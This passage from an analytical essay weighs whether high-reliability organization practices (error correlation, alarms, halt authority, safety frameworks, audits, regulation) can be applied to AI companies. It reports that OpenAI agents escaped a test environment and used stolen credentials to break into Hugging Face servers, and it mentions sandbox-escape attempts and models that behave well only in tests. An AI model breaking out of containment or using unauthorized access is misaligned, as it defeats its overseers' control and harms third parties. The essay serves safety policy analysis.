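Dietterich wanted systems built from diverse models, so that no single model's error would be decisive. But LLMs from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

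When AI agents vote, even a small correlation between their errors can greatly weaken a reliability guarantee. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) invoke HRO theory for a system in which up to thirteen agents vote on each step. They report 3.4 errors per million steps from agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. They also report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. At that value, their own formula for correlated errors guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million steps.

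The best reply is that builders can measure diversity instead of assuming it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), switching to a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. But a team's advantage over a single judge was largest (10 points) where their errors differed most, and smallest (3 points) where their errors were most alike. The comparison covers only six set-ups.

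Voting may also be the wrong way to use a diverse set of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Dietterich told Neumann (2019), in *AI Profiles*, that ensembles should supply several explanations of an odd event. Showing people the minority answers would keep correct answers that a vote discards, though someone would still have to recognize them.

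### False alarms and watched staff

An alarm that goes off for the rarest one in a thousand readings will sound about 86 times a day on a sensor that reports every second, even when nothing is wrong. A real plant has many sensors, and people soon learn to ignore such alarms.

A sensible design would stop work for very few alarms, refer some to a person and only record the rest. Dietterich also wants detectors to learn from users' feedback about which alarms matter. This should reduce the number of unimportant alarms, but the detectors can also learn to ignore dangers that the organization overlooks. For example, NASA's managers would presumably have marked the shuttle's tile damage as unimportant.

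Dietterich's 2021 talk describes a method for setting an alarm's threshold with a guaranteed limit on the share of novel cases it misses. The method needs a sample that already contains some of those cases, even if nobody has labelled them. When they are rare, halving their share roughly quadruples the data required. The guarantee therefore requires the most data for the rare failures that a high-reliability organization worries about most, and it is unavailable for failures that have never happened.

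Watching the staff raises a different problem, because people who expect a machine to report their lapses may stop reporting mistakes themselves. The organization would then lose the information that the first trait depends on. The best answer comes from aviation, where the NTSB wanted every airline to analyse its routine flight data for signs of risk but found that such programmes are viable only if the data stay confidential. An AI monitor could follow the same rule and keep its records from anyone who decides on pay or discipline. Confidentiality is harder when the system halts an operation, because everyone on shift may know whose behaviour caused it. Aircraft carriers do not punish a sailor for a mistaken halt, and that protection would have to extend to the person whose lapse triggered a halt.

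### Who may override a halt?

In recent agent systems, it is mostly people who can stop work. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that designers increasingly treat human approval gates, where an agent pauses before a risky action, as a core part of the system. At Isotopes AI, critic agents can stop other agents. Dietterich goes further than either by proposing that software should stop people.

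Dietterich told Neumann that the human team leader should keep ultimate responsibility, even after delegating an action to the AI. The leader therefore presumably needs a way to overrule the AI when it halts an action by mistake. But overconfidence is one of the faults the system is supposed to catch, and an overconfident leader is the person most likely to overrule it. The captain of the Colgan flight overrode a device that had responded correctly.

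One solution is to let the system stop work but never start it, like the sailor on the carrier's deck, and to require a second person to agree before work resumes. The organization would record each halt and override so that it could learn which were mistaken. This suits work that can wait, such as that of a police control room or a planned surgery. When an aircraft stalls, there is no time to find a second person, so its designers have to decide in advance whether the pilot's or the machine's commands take priority.

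## Whether AI companies can be held to the standard

Dietterich wrote his rule for organizations that deploy AI, such as navies and police forces. Most later discussion concerns the companies that develop the most capable models, and his note has had little direct influence on that discussion. In an early post on an AI alignment forum, someone who kept large computer systems running for a living recommended the note, mainly for treating the AI as a member of the organization. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside cited it in the chapter on organizational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They recommended the practices of high-reliability organizations to AI developers but warned that they are "not a panacea".

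Other writers came to the subject by different routes. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) grew out of conversations with the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, takes its account of high-reliability organizations (HROs) from Roberts and from Weick and Sutcliffe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) builds on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch and does not cite Dietterich. These writers' interest in organizations therefore doesn't show that Dietterich persuaded anyone, nor is it new evidence for HRO theory, since they all rely on the same older case studies.

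Extending the rule to developers is a smaller change than it seems, because AI companies also operate their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, and obtain information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI was still evaluating these agents, so it was operating them as well as developing them, and Dietterich's rule as written would cover it.

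### Slow feedback

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* doubts that the theory has much to offer a research company. Power plants, flight decks and hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks, and their mistakes tend to cause accidents quickly. An AI company may not discover a dangerous flaw in a model until long after training it, or until after selling it. The post suggests that designing new aircraft would be a closer comparison than flying them, and that research on dangerous microbes might be another, but its author had not found good studies of either.

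Parts of an AI company do get quick feedback. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. This gives the engineers some of the authority of the sailor on the carrier's deck, and it works in software that changes every day.

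The tool depends on failures being common, easy to count and mostly harmless. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that site reliability engineering aims for the right amount of failure, whereas safety work tries to avoid certain losses entirely. A company could not sensibly budget for a few break-ins a year by its own agents. It could instead count near misses, such as blocked attempts to escape a sandbox, and stop work when they become more frequent. This would help only with dangers that show up in testing.

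The same 2022 post raises a problem with deferring to expertise. The people at an AI company who are best at designing models may not be the best at imagining how those models could go wrong, so it is unclear which experts should decide. On a flight deck, by contrast, the person who knows most about a fault usually also knows why it is dangerous.

### Technology that nobody fully understands

La Porte described HROs as having nearly full knowledge of their technology, which no AI company has. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how his colleagues worked at an engineering firm where he used to be a physicist. They built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's corona.

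They knew exactly what a device had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and loads it had to survive. They had a model that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They then tested the device in vacuum chambers and centrifuges, more to compare the measurements with the predictions than to see whether it passed, because a mismatch would mean the model had left something out. The probe's instrument worked the first time, although nobody could reproduce the corona on Earth.

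Byrnes argues that nobody can yet do this kind of engineering for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. No one could write a specification for it, because much of its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Jeff Bezos, for example, could not have specified a cloud computing business when he started Amazon in 1994. Any test that was safe to run would also differ greatly from a world in which such systems could seize power. Byrnes still calls this kind of engineering the "bare minimum" for AI companies, and says they lack the capability, culture, time and, generally, the desire to do it.

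One commenter replied that engineers could specify just the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that allow them, as Leveson's methods do. This is a smaller task than specifying everything the system should do. But Byrnes had already answered a similar suggestion by saying that nobody knows how to engineer even "don't break the law" into an AI to the standard his colleagues worked to.

His argument is mostly about what people know about the device, while HRO theory is about how they behave around it. The two overlap. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), whose author comes from oil refining and chemicals, lists the investigation of near misses as part of reliability engineering, along with statistics, risk assessment and maintenance planning. Still, a company could let any engineer halt a training run and understand its models no better than before. Kroll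 and colleagues note that HROs can sometimes stay safe with unreliable parts if they actively manage the known weaknesses. An AI company can do this for failures it has already seen, such as users tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Good habits help much less with a model that behaves well in every test but badly in the world.

### Rivalry

An AI company that delays a release for safety may lose customers to a rival. Kroll and colleagues list "permanent rush cultures" among the common causes of disaster. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service faster, and the submarine later sank. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the night shift did not recognize the dangerous condition the delay had created.

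Some AI companies' safety policies make allowances for competition. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allow the companies to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's May 2025 version said that if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". This has some logic, because one company's restraint prevents little harm if another releases the same capability. But if every company reasons this way, safeguards across the industry will fall to the level of the least careful company.

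Rivalry alone does not make high reliability impossible. Airlines compete fiercely and rarely crash, partly because regulators hold them all to the same rules. Safety can suffer when that oversight weakens, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing modified an old design to catch up with Airbus, and its own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Managers at the regulator overruled concerns raised by their own engineers. Two of the planes crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. The comparison suggests that AI companies would need an independent overseer, which few of them have had.

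### Culture and drift

A company might still want to become an HRO. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality. Engineers' sincere and specific warnings before the *Challenger* launch also failed to stop it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organization must permit objections and agree in advance which ones will stop the work.

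This is a useful correction to the five traits, which emphasize attitudes more than authority. It also makes the idea easier to apply, because a regulator can require a protected way to report problems and check that somebody outside the product team has the power to delay a release, whereas it cannot order engineers to be preoccupied with failure.

Barkett and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster through what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers saw damage to the shuttle's O-rings on flight after flight and documented it openly. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof had reversed, and engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

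The paper identifies four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational divisions that keep warnings from the people in charge, and overseers who grow too close to the companies they oversee. It finds all four in AI development. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the company may take this as proof that the model and the tests are good, and use the same tests on a more capable successor.

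The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. The paper's three cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, are all disasters, so they cannot show how often organizations under the same pressures avoid disaster. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem because they studied only successes. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun", and that resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies could also mean that companies are learning. They propose dating every policy change to see whether it followed new safety findings or a competitor's move, which is a good test, but they don't report that anyone has run it.

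Even if they are right about the drift, preoccupation with failure guards against the false assurance that misled NASA. Their own recommendations resemble HRO practice, including written answers to every safety objection and an independent power to halt. They would also require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, so that nobody has to prove danger to stop it.

### What the companies have promised

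The most detailed comparison of AI companies with older hazardous industries comes from the non-profit SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

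Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean a company falls below a legal minimum. But a company that copied the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

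Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. NVIDIA did best, with 75%, for promising to build attention to risk into engineers' daily work, interview them about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. SaferAI did not design its criteria around the five traits, but several of them come close:

| Trait | Closest criterion | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified | All 12 companies at 10% or less |
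| Reluctance to simplify | People whose job is to challenge management's decisions | 7 of 12 at 10% or less |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watching for new risks after release | 9 of 12 at 10% or less |
| Commitment to resilience | Plans and drills for emergencies | NVIDIA 75%, five companies at 10% or less |
| Deference to expertise | An expert committee that advises management | OpenAI 90%, Meta and Naver 25%, Anthropic 10% |

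The last match is the weakest. OpenAI's leaders can decide without their advisory group, whereas in an HRO the decision passes to whoever knows most. The companies did best on fixed procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where 10 of the 12 scored at least 50%. Formal risk management relies on settled roles and reporting lines, but Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld praised organizations whose structure could loosen in a crisis. A company could therefore score well on these procedures without giving a junior engineer the authority to stop anything.

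All these scores measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a careless company with a good policy writer would score higher than a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on evaluation results, although it had promised to share them. Rankings also depend on which evidence the rater considers. Meta and Google DeepMind are almost level in this study, at 21% and 20%, but the rating site AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic replaced the framework behind its 34% in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment.

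### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI gives a rare view of how an AI company behaves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have reached an outside AI safety organization.

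OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports both accounts, and the public evidence does not establish which is right.

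HRO theory allows a company to punish some leaks. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* summarizes a book by Weick and Sutcliffe that calls for a "just culture", in which the organization defines acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and does not punish failures that arise from acceptable behaviour. If OpenAI had clearly told its staff what they could share with METR, and the three ignored those limits, the dismissals could meet that standard. If the limits were unclear, the company punished people for a judgement their work required.

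The dispute's effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged open disagreement. Employees who don't know what they can safely say will probably say less than they are allowed to, and the company will then hear about fewer problems. OpenAI's framework had scored only 25% on speaking up in SaferAI's study, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not commit the company to avoid retaliation. However, OpenAI disclosed the break-in and brought in an outside investigator, which a company determined to hide its failures would be unlikely to do. One dispute is also not enough evidence to judge the culture of the whole company.

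### Who could enforce the standard

Outside auditors could examine culture directly, but they seldom do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that assessments up to December 2025 mostly tested models and gave comparatively little attention to safety culture. They argue for judging the whole company, because auditors can learn little from a well-behaved public product about riskier models the company uses internally. Interviews with staff might be the only way to discover a habit of cutting corners.

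They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and ask key staff about reporting lines. The next level takes months at least. Auditors interview people across the company, read records of decisions and past incidents, and compare practice with written policy. This is the lowest level that could reveal much about the five traits. The two highest levels, which involve years of continuous access and are meant to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

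Such audits also have weaknesses. Auditors who depend on a few large clients may go easy on them, as happened before the collapse of Enron. Interviews work only if employees feel free to talk to outsiders, and that freedom is in dispute at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues treat safety culture as changing slowly enough for periodic checks, but a submarine crew can lose its good habits within hours.

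The law currently relies more on documents. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code also covers the organization itself, since its safety and security chapter calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. An HRO researcher would look for something close to these signs, but a regulator that reads only the company's own account of them is still relying on documents.

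California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle models used only inside the company. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, since a company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate that commitment. The law is closest to HRO practice where it protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, a list that does not include private evaluators such as METR.
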